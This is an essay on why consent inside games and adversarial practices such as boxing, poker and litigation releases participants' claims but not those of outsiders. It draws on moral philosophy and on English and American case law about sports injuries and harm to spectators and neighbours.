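# Why permissions inside games and adversarial practices cover participants but not outsiders

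## Claims, consent and the people a practice affects

Adversarial practices, such as boxing, poker, litigation, elections and competitive markets, are rule-governed activities in which everyone expects the participants to work against one another. Their rules allow conduct that would be wrong almost anywhere else. Boxers hit each other in the head, poker players try to mislead each other about their cards, and lawyers press arguments that they privately doubt. The usual defence of this conduct is that the participants agreed to it. The boxer chose to fight and the poker player chose to sit down, so neither can complain when an opponent plays by the rules. This is a good answer to the boxer and the poker player, but adversarial practices also affect people who agreed to nothing, and it is much less clear how the conduct could be justified to them.

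Consider a bluff. Anna, holding a worthless hand, raises as though it were a strong one. Ben, who has the better cards, folds and loses £200. Anna has misled Ben, but Ben sat down knowing that people bluff in poker, and was hoping to do the same to Anna. Suppose, though, that the £200 was part of the month's rent. Then the bluff also leaves Ben's wife short, and she never sat down at the table. (She may not know there was a game.)

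A boxer agrees to a bout in which each fighter tries to hit the other. But if he suffers lasting brain damage, his daughter may spend years looking after him, even though nobody asked for her consent to the bout.

The advocate's case involves more people. Lawyers do not have to believe in the positions they argue. According to a comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 3.1. Meritorious Claims and Contentions*, a lawyer's action is not frivolous merely because the lawyer expects the client to lose, provided there is a good-faith argument to make. Samuel Johnson, in a remark that James Boswell published in 1785 and that Scottish Legal News' *Quote of the day* reprints, said that the judge decides whether a cause is just and that the lawyer has no business with the matter unless the client asks. Suppose an advocate argues, despite private doubts, that a supplier broke a contract.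 Her client chose to take the case to court, but the supplier and the bookkeeper whom the court has ordered to testify did not choose to be there. If the advocate suggests in her closing speech that a former employee of the supplier falsified the delivery records, his reputation may suffer without his knowing about the trial.

### Claims and how people give them up

The basic notion for explaining what agreement does in these cases is a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to that person* to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Some claims come from contracts and promises, but others need no prior dealings. A child's claim against abuse, for example, holds against every other person, and so does your claim not to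 be punched. The boxer's opponent had this claim before the two met, and everyone outside the arena has it too.

To wrong someone is to breach a duty you owe to that person in particular. If a friend promises to collect you from the station and forgets, your friend wrongs you but not the other people on the platform, even if they are inconvenienced too.

The holder of a claim can often waive it, releasing someone from the matching duty. A neighbour who invites you in, for example, waives the claim that you stay off the property. Consent is a waiver that is voluntary, sufficiently informed, and given by the person whose claim it is. A patient who holds out an arm after the nurse has explained the blood test consents to the needle. Someone who signs away a motorbike under threat of death does not consent to losing it. Manson uses this last example in the entry *The Scope of Consent* and concludes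 that such a signature permits nothing.

How much people must know to consent depends on the setting. Medicine has a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* counts consent as fully informed only when a competent patient has received full disclosure and understood all of it. No poker player comes close to that standard, and it would be odd to require it. Even in medicine, as Manson points out, a patient can permit a blood test without knowing that the syringe came from Scotland.

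Consent also has a scope, which is the range of acts, persons and times that it covers. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent* (a book with the same title as Manson's entry), defines it more briefly as the range of actions that people permit by giving consent. A homely example comes from Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. You tell a friend that she can stay in your summer house while you are away. May she bring her partner? Her dog? Manson adds that a woman who lets one person into her home does not thereby let in anybody else, or allow the visitor to kiss her. And if she does say yes to a kiss, and the man walks out and returns twenty years later to collect, the yes has presumably lapsed. People often set such limits on purpose, waiving some claims and keeping others, which is one of two kinds of condition that Chadha, in *Conditional Consent*, distinguishes.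 (The other kind settles whether the person waives anything at all.)

Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent. It might depend on what the consenter privately intended, or on what she managed to communicate. Dougherty argues that it depends on the evidence of what she intended, including conventions and past dealings. Woodard objects that this makes scope very hard to work out in a real dispute. The disagreement matters in the dog example but much less for people outside a practice, because all of these views start from something the consenter thought or did. A person who has neither thought nor done anything about the matter has given no consent to interpret.

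Consent is also limited because it normally releases people only from duties to the person who consents. If a boxer has promised his daughter that he will never fight again, he still wrongs her by fighting, even though his opponent's consent means that he does not wrong the opponent by hitting him.

### Harm without wronging

A person can lose a great deal without being wronged. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observes that whoever succeeds in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession gains from the disappointment and wasted effort of others, yet the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this sort of loss. A person can also be wronged without being harmed, as when a stranger spends an afternoon in your garden while you are on holiday and leaves it exactly as it was.

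Mill's exception is that society should step in when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. But boxing consists of force, and a bluff, though not legally fraud, is an attempt to take someone's money by getting them to believe something false. So the boxer and the poker player can't justify what they do just by pointing out that competitors have no claim against losing. Ben has no claim against losing £200, but he ordinarily has a claim against being tricked out of it, just as the boxer's opponent ordinarily has a claim against being hit. If Anna and the boxer do nothing wrong, something must have removed those claims.

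The difference between harming and wronging also helps with the families. GambleAware's *Understanding what drives gambling harm for affected others* (2026) cites an estimate that a single person who gambles negatively affects six others. The figure concerns gambling in general, and presumably fits heavy gambling better than a monthly game among friends. Either way, a count of the people harmed does not settle who has wronged them. Ben's wife plausibly has a complaint against Ben, who gambled the rent. It is harder to see what complaint she has against Anna, who won the money from a willing player. If she has none, then the bluff harms her without Anna wronging her, and Anna never needed her permission. (Perhaps the answer changes if Anna knew that it was the rent.)

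### Participants, involuntary participants and bystanders

A participant is someone who voluntarily entered a practice knowing roughly what its rules allow. Ben is a participant in the poker game, the boxer's opponent in the bout, and the advocate's client in the lawsuit. Both conditions are necessary, so a tourist who joins a poker game for money, thinking it is a friendly game for matchsticks, is not a participant in it, even though he is sitting at the table holding cards.

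An involuntary participant has a position in a practice without having chosen it. Courts have many such participants. The bookkeeper is there under subpoena, a court order to testify, and faces an advocate whose job may be to make her look unreliable. The supplier has to defend the case or lose it. Ordinary poker and boxing have no involuntary participants, which is partly why they are such easy examples. If an officer ordered a recruit into the ring, it would no longer be obvious that the recruit's opponent is permitted to hit him.

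A bystander, or outsider, is someone whom the practice affects but who holds no position in it and never entered it. Ben's wife is a bystander to the poker game, the injured boxer's daughter to the bout, and the former employee to the lawsuit. Their complaints differ, and the former employee's looks the strongest, because people generally owe it to one another not to spread damaging accusations that they have reason to doubt. English law nonetheless denies him a remedy. In a 1928 judgment published by the legal database BAILII, the Court of Appeal supposed that very few barristers make speeches without defaming someone. It held that absolute privilege protects those statements, because the State has an interest in barristers speaking without fear of a lawsuit. That reason rests on public policy, not on anything the former employee agreed to, and his inability to sue does not by itself show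 that the advocate has not wronged him.

These classes sort people by their relation to a particular practice, or even a particular game, so the same person can belong to more than one. The Gambling Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, found in its 2024 survey data that some of the people affected by someone else's gambling also gamble. If Ben's wife plays poker on Thursdays, she is a participant in that game and still a bystander to Ben's.

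### The problem of permissible violation

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) calls the general puzzle here the "problem of permissible violation". The problem is to explain what could justify tactics that harm others, and that would wrongfully violate them or their rights if someone used them outside the adversary role. In the terms above, the question is how the rules of a practice can make permissible what would otherwise wrong someone. Any group can make up rules. A group of pickpockets could found a league with a points system and a referee. The members might then permissibly pick one another's pockets, but the league's rules would not make it permissible to pick anyone else's.

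Applbaum sharpens the puzzle with two imaginary countries. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage by any means that penalties do not deter, and a man named Avarice talks another named Bully into buying a worthless painting. The people of Roland have the same motives, but each hands their interests over to a trustee and serves as trustee for somebody else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono, believing she has a duty to get Arista the best price. The deceptions and harms are the same as in Badland, yet the people of Roland pride themselves on their virtue because they are fulfilling professional obligations. Comity's promise to Arista cannot explain why she may deceive Bono. Applbaum argues that a promise to wrong a third person has no moral force, whether a contract killer or a "contract liar" makes it. Similarly, the advocate's agreement with her client explains why she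 works for the client, but it does not settle what she may do to the supplier, the bookkeeper and the man at home.

One could deny that there is anything to explain, because a bluff is just a move in poker and what looks like deception in court is really zealous advocacy. Applbaum replies that the old description still applies, so people can still judge the act in ordinary terms. This seems right, most obviously for boxing, where a jab is still a punch in the face. It is less obvious for poker, since nobody can raise outside a game with betting rounds. But even if players are bound by the game's own terms for what they do to each other, an outsider has no reason to accept them.

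People do not consent to a practice just by knowing about it. Political candidates may expect their opponents to slander them without consenting to it, and Applbaum complains that people easily confuse expectation with consent. Somebody who leaves a bicycle in a rough street expects thieves but has not waived any claim against them. Applbaum concludes that adversary institutions justify much less harm than their defenders suppose, though he thinks an argument from fair play can support some permissions.

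Applbaum concedes that if utilitarianism or something close to it is correct, there is no deep objection to an adversarial practice whose benefits at least match its burdens, whoever bears them. The problem arises for those who think a justification must give each burdened person reasons she could reasonably accept. On that view, a gain to somebody else does not cancel Ben's claims.

Consent is at least the right kind of solution for participants, because the claims they waived were their own. Outsiders have waived nothing, and other people generally cannot waive their claims for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, owning a computer includes an immunity against others waiving your claim that people leave it alone. Manson notes that parents can permit medical treatment for their own young children but not for anyone else's. One person can therefore sometimes consent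 for another, but parents have a special authority over their children, and two boxers have no such authority over a man in the street.

Something other than consent might still remove or outweigh an outsider's claim, but it would be better to name it than to pretend that the outsider agreed. A 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, a guide to American law on civil wrongs, accepts the old maxim that a person who consents suffers no legal injury. It also warns that courts sometimes "deem" people to have consented to conduct they actually objected to, and recommends that courts give the real ground instead, such as self-defence or necessity. For adversarial practices, the narrower question is whether a permission that arises inside the practice can cover someone who never joined it, and what could replace that person's consent.

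## How entering a contest permits blows and bluffs, and only between those who entered

When two boxers, Marcus and Lee, enter the ring, each releases the other from the duty not to hit him. Marcus may hit Lee because Lee entered. Marcus's own entry exposes him to Lee's punches, but it would not permit him to hit anybody if Lee had stayed at home. The usual answer to how agreeing to the rules of a game can remove ordinary moral constraints, given by the philosopher Burnham (2006), is that a player consents to having certain acts done to him and equally gains the right to do them. This describes the match well enough, but it leaves out that the player's right comes from his opponent's consent.

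### What a player waives, and for how long

Lee has to choose to fight and know roughly what a fight involves. He must also be competent to consent, as Kershnar and Kelly point out in *Rights and consent in mixed martial arts* (2019). All of these conditions have borderline cases. Competence rules out small children, and a lawyer's post on the blog Combat Sports Law, *Is Sport Structured Brain Trauma Child Abuse?*, reports on a journal article that answers yes. It is harder to tell whether a choice is voluntary when a fighter badly needs the money. Nicholas Dixon, the philosopher Kershnar and Kelly are answering, thinks that poverty in effect coerces some fighters. Perhaps it does, but needing the money can't be enough on its own to undo consent, or hardly anyone would have consented to their job.

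To consent to the fight, Lee must know that Marcus will aim at his head and that some boxers suffer lasting brain damage, but he need not know that Marcus likes to open with a left hook. If Marcus has hidden plaster in his hand wraps, Lee has not agreed to be hit by those hands. Secret doping is a harder case. Combat Sports Law suggests, by analogy with a Canadian Supreme Court decision on fraud and sexual consent, that it could also undo a fighter's consent.

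Ben, the poker player who lost £200, waived his claim that Anna not mislead him about her cards, but not his claims against marked cards or against Anna going through his coat. Neither of them ever listed these terms. They agreed to play poker, and the rules determined what they waived, much as a regular who asks for "the usual" orders a drink he hasn't named. The permission itself comes from the players' agreement. Steven Weimer, who defends a consent-based ethics of sport, treats deception similarly. In *Autonomous Authorization of Deception in Sport*, he argues that the ethics of a deceptive move ultimately depend on whether it conforms to what the players have authorised, not on its relation to the skills of the sport.

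Football players know that opponents will sometimes tackle late, and they presumably accept some of that even though the rules forbid it. Agreeing to a risk of harm is different from agreeing to the harm itself, a distinction Lord Mustill drew in the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), a criminal case about consensual injury. A rugby player, he said, agrees to tackles that would otherwise be painful batteries and accepts the risk that one of them will injure him badly, but he does not agree to anyone injuring him badly on purpose. A boxer has agreed to more, since he knows that his opponent will be trying to hurt him.

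Waiving one duty also doesn't cancel every other duty between the same two people. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, imagines a patient who permits a surgeon to perform either of two operations. If the surgeon performs the one she believes is worse for him, she may still wrong him, because she also owes him a duty of care. Similarly, a beginner who spars with a boxing coach has agreed to take some punches, but he hasn't released the coach from the duty to look after him.

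These permissions also have limits. If Marcus hits Lee after the final bell, Lee has already regained his ordinary claim not to be hit, though a punch already on its way when the bell rings is presumably covered. A footballer who breaks a rival's jaw thirty yards from the ball can't justify it by saying that the rival agreed to play. Players can also withdraw. Once Lee has retired on his stool between rounds, Marcus may not hit him. In poker, Ben can leave after any hand, but he can't take back the £200 he lost to Anna's bluff, because she had his permission to bluff at the time.

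The permission to hit a boxer lapses when he is unconscious because he agreed to a contest that stops when he can no longer defend himself. His inability to consent at that moment doesn't explain the lapse, since a patient under anaesthetic can't consent either. The surgeon may carry on cutting because the patient agreed beforehand to an operation that would take place while he was unconscious. Mixed martial arts is less clear, because the fight continues until the referee ends it. Kershnar and Kelly mention that Mark Hunt, a fighter in the sport's biggest promotion, stops hitting opponents once he has knocked them out, even before the referee steps in. Hunt is being generous if fighters agree to everything that the referee has not yet stopped. Otherwise, he is only giving his opponents their due.

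### An argument for permissible violence

Kershnar and Kelly defend mixed martial arts on the premise that an act is morally permissible if it infringes nobody's moral rights and violates no other side-constraint, meaning a restriction that holds even when breaking it would do the most good. They argue that violence in mixed martial arts is permissible because it neither infringes anyone's rights nor violates any such constraint.

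Kershnar and Kelly support the first premise by arguing that a wrong act wrongs somebody, and that to wrong somebody is to infringe a right of theirs. But some wrong acts may wrong nobody in particular. Healey describes a man who owns a painting of undisputed genius and lets someone else destroy it. Even if no individual has a claim that the painting survive, whoever destroys it may breach a general duty to respect great art. Kershnar and Kelly acknowledge the possibility of such "free-floating" wrongs, and they could save the premise by counting the duty to art among the other side-constraints. But the premise then comes close to the truism that an act is permissible when nothing makes it wrong, and the argument depends entirely on the second premise.

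Dixon disputes the second premise. He regards a mixed martial arts fight as a prolonged mutual assault in which the fighters treat each other as objects to be injured, and he doesn't think consent makes this permissible, any more than it does dwarf-tossing. Kershnar and Kelly reply that plenty of fighters respect their opponents, and that nobody has a right to another person's good opinion anyway. They also argue that if degrading treatment wrongs a fighter only when he notices it and it affects him, then the harm explains the wrong, and the degradation is just a way of causing that harm. They find it mysterious how degradation could wrong him if it never affects him. This second point is less convincing than the first, because people can wrong you without your noticing, as a stranger does by spending an afternoon in your garden. But Dixon would still have to say which of the fighter's claims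 the degradation breaches, and why the fighter can't waive that claim.

Dixon answers that the claim may be inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot give it up. Kershnar and Kelly argue instead that if rights protect our control over our own lives, that control includes the power to give rights up, and they conclude that all rights are alienable. They don't need this startling conclusion. Waiving a claim against punches for twenty-five minutes is different from selling oneself into slavery, because the fighter normally leaves with the same powers of choice he had when he entered.

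A more serious gap is that the second premise concerns *anyone's* rights, but only the two fighters consent. In summarising their argument, Kershnar and Kelly move from the valid consent of both fighters to the conclusion that the fight infringes no moral right. Their reasoning supports only the narrower claim, which they make elsewhere in the paper, that valid consent makes an act permissible *with regard to the consenter*. To show that a fight wrongs nobody, they would have to add that nobody besides the fighters has a claim against it. That is often true, but if a boxer has promised his daughter that he will never fight again, she has such a claim.

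### What courts let players consent to

English criminal law gives consent much less weight. Lord Woolf said in *Regina v Barnes* (2004) that the victim's consent is always a defence when no bodily harm results, but that, outside exceptional situations, a person cannot consent to bodily harm. In *Brown*, the leading authority, the House of Lords upheld by a majority the convictions of a group of men who had injured others, with their consent, in sado-masochistic sex. Lord Templeman accepted that consent counts in certain lawful activities, including boxing, tattooing and ear-piercing.

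The judges in *Brown* looked back to *Coney*, an 1882 case about two men who fought in a roped ring near a highway before a crowd of more than a hundred. All the judges in *Coney* agreed that a prize-fight is an assault even if both men are willing. Those who gave reasons said that such fights endangered life and drew disorderly crowds. One of them, Mr Justice Hawkins, said that a man may compromise his own civil rights but not the public interest. This fits the idea of a personal waiver fairly well, because Hawkins denied only that the fighters could give up other people's complaints, not that they could give up their own against each other. The old crime of maiming had a similar basis, since a man who let another disable him deprived the King of a soldier.

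Professional boxing fits this reasoning badly, because boxers fight for money before large crowds and try to knock each other unconscious. Lord Mustill, who dissented in *Brown*, concluded that no satisfying legal explanation was possible and that society simply chooses to tolerate the sport. The Court of Appeal was a little more hopeful in *BM, R v* (2018), a case about a man who had removed a customer's ear at the customer's request. The judges thought that sporting exceptions may bring a social benefit, and that this "may even be true of boxing". The Court of Appeal's *Martin Hobday v R* (2025) followed that decision and left any change in the law to Parliament. It also held that where consent does count, it must be voluntary, informed and given by someone with the capacity to consent.

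Giving someone a bloody nose can be lawful in a gym and criminal outside it. Two youths quarrelled in an English street and agreed to settle the matter with their fists. In a judgment published by BAILII, the Court of Appeal said that such fights are unlawful regardless of consent if the fighters intend or cause actual bodily harm, because it is not in the public interest for people to hurt each other for no good reason. The ruling did not affect properly conducted sport. The two youths had agreed to fight just as two boxers do, so it is hard to see how either wronged the other. The public interest is a reason to punish such a fight, but it does not give either fighter a complaint against the other.

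Under the sporting exception, a bad foul may well wrong an opponent without being a crime. 5RB, a barristers' chambers, summarises *R v Barnes*, in which an amateur footballer seriously injured an opponent's leg while attempting a sliding tackle. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury how to tell which acts players accept by taking part. It said prosecution should be reserved for conduct grave enough to deserve it, since most organised sports discipline their own players. Edge Hill University's guide to the subject concludes that incidents close to the play are unlikely to be crimes even in amateur football.

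The California Supreme Court considered a sports injury in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a civil case. Kendra Knight and Michael Jewett joined a half-time game of touch football at a Super Bowl party. After a collision, she told him not to play so roughly. On the next play he jumped for a pass, knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and she eventually lost her little finger. The court ruled for Jewett, holding that a player who is merely careless does not breach a duty of care to another player. He would have to injure her intentionally, or act so recklessly that his conduct fell completely outside the ordinary range of the sport.

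In a later case about a student swimmer, the California Supreme Court explained the rule on the grounds that some risk is inherent in most sports and that a stricter duty would discourage vigorous play. That reasoning is about what is good for the game. If the permission depends on consent, Knight's warning matters more than the court allowed, because she had narrowed what she was agreeing to and believed Jewett had acknowledged it. If he charged in as before, he wronged her, whether or not he was legally liable. If he was being careful and landed badly, he probably did not wrong her, because people collide even in gentle games.

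Although these rulings differ, they reduce protection only among people taking part. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), which concerned a woman who fractured her wrist on a bumper car, the California Supreme Court described the doctrine as removing the ordinary duty to protect "other participants" from inherent risks. A club's duty to the neighbours of its ground is a separate question.

### Can a well-designed game do the work of consent?

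Some philosophers think that consent explains too little about why it is all right to compete. Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, starts from Bernard Suits's idea that to play a game is to take on unnecessary obstacles for the sake of the activity they make possible. Nguyen is interested in what he calls striving play, in which people try hard to win but care about the struggle rather than the victory. If Anna and Ben are both playing poker like this, her bluff gives Ben what he came for, which is a difficult decision. Their competition becomes a way of cooperating. (It is doubtful that anyone plays this way with the rent.)

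Nguyen argues that this result requires well-designed rules and players who suit the game and each other, not just agreement. The players don't have to be kind. Nguyen has had unpleasant guests who ruined the conversation until he brought out a board game. They then tried to destroy everybody in the game, and the others had a good time.

Nguyen contrasts this view with Weimer's, which rests mainly on consent. In the example Nguyen uses to explain Weimer, violent retaliation would promote athletic excellence in baseball, but the players have agreed to forbid it. Weimer thinks the agreement takes priority. Likewise, if you have promised to pick someone up from the airport, you can't stay home to study mathematics just because that would be a finer human achievement.

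Nguyen offers two imagined cases against Weimer. In the first, a superb martial artist seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent, and then crushes and humiliates them. In the second, a man who is angry with his wife suggests an evening of Diplomacy, a board game full of lying and betrayal, suspecting that she will hate it. He warns her, knowing that she is too stubborn to refuse, and she is miserable all night. The beginners and the wife agreed to play, and nobody broke a rule. Nguyen thinks both men still behaved badly, which seems right.

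Healey's account of consent suggests how Nguyen can be right about the men even if they didn't *wrong* their opponents by landing the punches and telling the lies. A claim normally settles what others may do. If Lee has a claim against being punched, Marcus should simply not punch him, rather than weigh Lee's pain against his own need for practice. If Lee consents, he waives that claim, and Marcus has to weigh the reasons on both sides. Lee's pain still counts against punching him, and his consent gives Marcus no positive reason to do it. The martial artist has the beginner's permission, but his only reason for punching him is that he enjoys humiliating people. So he can be acting badly without infringing the claim that the beginner waived.

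Nguyen similarly thinks that consent is probably the right way to think about physical harm in sport. In his view, he would be within his rights to keep pummelling an outclassed friend who had agreed to the match, though it would be better to stop and play something else. His theory is most useful for explaining which games are worth playing.

Even a well-designed contest needs consent, however. Suppose a stranger loves boxing and is Marcus's equal in weight and skill. If Marcus jumps out at him in a car park, wearing gloves and following the rules, it might be the best fight of the stranger's life, but Marcus still has no permission to start it. Good design does even less for people who aren't playing. Nguyen points out that whether hostility is turned into something good depends on the attitude of the person on the receiving end. Lee may value the struggle, but if he is badly injured, his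 daughter has to nurse him, which is not an interesting challenge she wanted to take on.

### Why a waiver is personal

On Healey's account, a person who consents to an act cancels a duty owed to her, or to someone in her care, such as her child, but leaves duties to other people unchanged. Suppose you tell a friend that he may eat your salad, but he has promised someone else that he won't. If he eats it, he wrongs the person he promised but not you. Similarly, if two surgeons consent to sex with each other when they should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life, they seriously wrong the patient but not each other.

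The argument about outsiders can now be put in steps. A and B are contestants, and C is anyone who has not entered.

1. B and C each have their own claims against A. A's duty to B is a different duty from A's duty to C, even if both are duties not to do the same sort of thing.
2. Consent removes a claim only if it comes from the person who holds the claim, or from someone with authority to waive it for them.
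3. By entering the contest, B waives some of B's claims against A.
4. C has not entered, has not authorised B to waive anything, and is not in B's care.
5. So B's entry leaves C's claims against A exactly as they were.
6. So if an act of A's would have wronged C before B entered, B's consent does nothing to stop it from wronging C afterwards.

The second step is the most important. It says that only the person who holds a claim, or someone they have authorised, can waive it. Authorised waivers are fairly common. For example, a boxer's manager can agree to a bout for him if the boxer has given the manager that power. But claims would protect people very little if others could waive them without authorisation. If Lee could waive the timekeeper's claim not to be punched without the timekeeper's authorisation, Marcus could get permission to punch the timekeeper by asking Lee.

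B's consent does sometimes make a difference to what A owes C. In a variant of the salad case, your friend has promised someone not to eat your salad *without asking you*. Your consent then lets him eat it without wronging that person, because it satisfies a condition in the promise, not because it waives the person's claim. An outsider's claim could have a similar condition. If Lee's daughter can demand only that Marcus not hit her father against her father's will, then Lee's consent settles the matter between her and Marcus. It is much harder to believe that her claim not to be hit *herself* depends on what her father has agreed to.

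The argument also leaves open which claims outsiders have. An outsider whom a contest merely disappoints, like the losers in Mill's overcrowded profession, may have had no claim to waive.

### Changing one feature of a boxing match at a time

Several features of an ordinary boxing match might make the punches permissible. The fighters choose to take part and know what the match involves. Each may hit back, gets something out of it, and can stop. To find out which of these features makes the punches permissible, we can imagine removing them one at a time.

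Take away choice first. An officer orders a recruit into the ring, but leaves everything else in place, including the gloves, the referee and a share of the prize money. The recruit has waived nothing, so an opponent who knows about the order wrongs him by hitting him. If the opponent doesn't know, we would blame the officer instead, but that excuses the opponent without giving him the recruit's permission. (This is one reason why it is controversial to compare soldiers with boxers, as some writers on war do.)

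Lack of knowledge has much the same effect. Suppose Lee thinks he has volunteered for a demonstration in which nobody will really be hit, and Marcus knows that Lee believes this. Marcus's first real punch wrongs Lee, because Lee chose to climb into the ring but not to be hit. Smaller gaps in knowledge matter less, and there is probably no exact point at which Lee knows enough.

Lee could agree to be hit without being allowed to hit back. A man might let a friend punch him in the stomach to show off how hard it is. It is a stupid game, and Nguyen would probably say that it turns nobody's aggression into anything worthwhile, but if the man understands what he is doing, his friend doesn't wrong him. Marcus, however, can't make it permissible to punch commuters on a railway platform by announcing that they may all punch him, because they never asked for that permission.

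If Lee tries to give up in the fourth round, and Marcus ignores him and keeps punching, the later punches wrong Lee even though the earlier ones didn't. So choosing to fight seems to include being free to leave throughout the fight. Lee might still try to give up that freedom at the start. A patient can agree to an operation that nobody could safely abandon halfway through, and Kershnar and Kelly, who think that people can give up any right, would presumably let Lee bind himself. But he probably couldn't do so for a whole fight, since a boxer learns a good deal in the first three rounds about whether he wants a fourth.

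Whether Marcus may punch Lee doesn't depend on whether Lee benefits. Suppose the promoter keeps all the money, and Lee knew this when he agreed to fight. The promoter may be exploiting him, but as Kershnar and Kelly say of the business side of fighting, that is a separate matter from the violence. Marcus's punches are as permissible as they were when Lee was getting half. And if Marcus pays £10,000 into the bank account of a stranger who has agreed to nothing, then punches him in the face, the payment doesn't make the punch permissible.

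## How sport, medical research and security testing treat people who never joined

Sport, medical research and security testing can all affect people who never agreed to take part. A batsman sometimes hits a cricket ball out of the ground, a medical trial can infect somebody other than the volunteer, and specialists hired by a company to break into its computers may end up inside somebody else's. The participants consent, often in writing, but their consent releases nobody from duties to outsiders. Each practice has therefore needed another way to settle what it owes people outside it.

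### Spectators

A spectator chose to come but not to play. The claimant in *Wooldridge v Sumner* was a photographer at a horse show, sitting on a bench inside the ring rather than behind the barriers with the other spectators. He knew little about horses and was paying the competition little attention. When a horse called Work of Art came galloping towards the bench, he took fright, tried to pull the woman beside him out of the way, and stepped or fell back into the horse's path. (The horse passed a few feet behind the bench, so he might have been safer sitting still.)

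He lost in the Court of Appeal in 1962, but not because he had accepted the danger by sitting there. In *Wooldridge v Sumner and Another*, the court held that a competitor cannot normally answer a spectator's claim with the maxim that a willing person suffers no wrong. That defence requires the spectator to have consented to the lack of reasonable care that created the risk, with full knowledge of the risk's nature and extent, and not merely to the risk of injury. Spectators at a horse show have hardly given that consent, since they expect the riders to be skilful.

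The court instead reduced the rider's duty. A competent rider who keeps to the rules isn't liable to spectators for errors of judgement or lapses of skill, but he is liable if he recklessly disregards their safety. The court reasoned that a spectator does not expect a competitor to be thinking about him. This is weak as it stands, because expecting something is different from permitting it. A better reason may be that nobody can ride at full speed and also watch the crowd, and that a spectator who knows this can stay behind the barrier. Even that reason fits the photographer only loosely, because he was there to take pictures, although ICLR's *Wooldridge v Sumner*, the law reporters' entry, describes him as a "non-paying spectator".

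American courts have relied more openly on the spectator's choice of seat. Under the baseball rule, a ballpark's owner must screen the seats behind home plate, where the danger is greatest, and provide enough screened seats for the people likely to want them on an ordinary day. A fan who sits elsewhere generally can't recover damages if a foul ball hits him. In *Akins v. Glens Falls City School District* (1981), New York's highest court applied the rule and decided against a woman hit by a foul ball while standing behind a three-foot fence near third base at a school field.

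The rule is easier to defend than an argument based only on what fans know about foul balls, because someone who turns down a protected seat has at least made a decision. But not everyone in the stands has made one. In September 2017 a foul ball struck a small girl at Yankee Stadium, and by the start of the next season all thirty major-league clubs had extended their netting. An adult may choose a child's seat, just as a parent may agree to a child's medical treatment, but that authority exists for the child's benefit, so it doesn't let the adult expose the child to every danger he would accept for himself.

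### Cricket balls beyond the boundary

On 9 August 1947, a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone as she stood in the road outside her house in Cheetham Hill, Manchester. She wasn't watching the match. A batsman had hit the ball out of the neighbouring ground, and she sued the club's committee and members, but not the batsman. According to Lord Porter's speech in the House of Lords in *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the ball had travelled about 78 yards to the fence and just under 100 yards to Miss Stone. The seven-foot fence stood on rising ground, so its top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years called the hit altogether exceptional. Lord Porter thought the evidence proved that about six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years.

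Miss Stone argued that a single earlier ball in the road was enough warning. The Lords disagreed and found for the club. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee another ball reaching the road and even hitting somebody, but he required injury to be likely enough that a reasonable person would anticipate it. Otherwise, he said, nobody could safely drive a car. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because a driver does everything possible to avoid a collision, while a batsman would be delighted to hit the ball out of the ground.

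Lord Reid, whose speech the High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) quotes at length, thought that a careful person must not create a substantial risk to others. He found Miss Stone's case close to the borderline, and would have decided for her if the risk had been more than extremely small. In judging the risk, he considered how likely and how serious an injury would be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. He said that a club should not play on its ground at all if it can't do so without creating a substantial risk to people outside.

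None of these judges suggested that Miss Stone had consented by living near a cricket club. They held that the club had not breached its duty to her, which suggests that, morally, she had a claim against substantial risks but not against every remote one. (Why anyone may impose even remote risks on strangers is a harder question.) A fielder standing close to the bat faces far greater danger than she did, but he has no complaint when an ordinary shot hits him, because he agreed to play. If his consent also covered people in the road, the Lords would not have needed to ask how often balls landed there.

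Lord Radcliffe thought that a reasonable club would have done nothing about the risk. He declined to say whether it would be equally proper to offer an injured person no consolation beyond the thought that social life has its risks, because he considered that question irrelevant to legal liability. It is relevant morally, because a club might be entitled to carry on playing and still owe something to the rare person it hurts.

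The neighbours of another cricket ground had a much stronger complaint. The Open University's *Legal cases* recounts the dispute in *Miller v Jackson* (1977), which arose in the village of Lintz, County Durham. The village had played cricket on the ground for about seventy years before a builder put houses beside it. The Millers bought one, and balls began to land in their garden. The club raised its fence to nearly fifteen feet, but six balls still cleared it in the 1975 season and nine in the next. In a passage that the High Court quotes, Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane contrasted this with a single unprecedented accident. Balls were certain to come over again, and he held the club negligent each time one did damage.

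A majority of the Court of Appeal agreed that the club was liable, but a different majority refused to stop the cricket. Lord Denning put the village's interest in its game above the Millers' interest in a quiet garden, and Lord Justice Cumming-Bruce gave weight to their having bought a house beside an obvious cricket ground. The court lifted the trial judge's injunction and awarded the couple £400. (The later judgment in *Lewis* says, mistakenly, that the Court of Appeal upheld the injunction.)

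This result is troubling if only the Millers could waive their claims. They had gone to court to stop the balls, so they had not agreed to them, and awarding them £400 does not turn their refusal into permission, any more than paying £10,000 into a stranger's bank account gives you permission to punch him. The award is better described as compensation for a wrong that the court allowed to continue for the village's sake. Lord Reid would presumably have been less willing to let the cricket continue, although he was discussing negligence, not the choice between damages and an injunction.

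*Lewis* shows how much can depend on what an outsider can see. Phoebe Lewis was walking through Battersea Park in August 2014 when she heard a shout and looked up, and a cricket ball hit her in the left eye. A county court awarded her £16,911.84, mainly because the council had not warned her. Mr Justice Stewart reversed the decision. He said that the pitch was in plain view of the path and that anyone would assume grown men playing cricket were using a hard ball.

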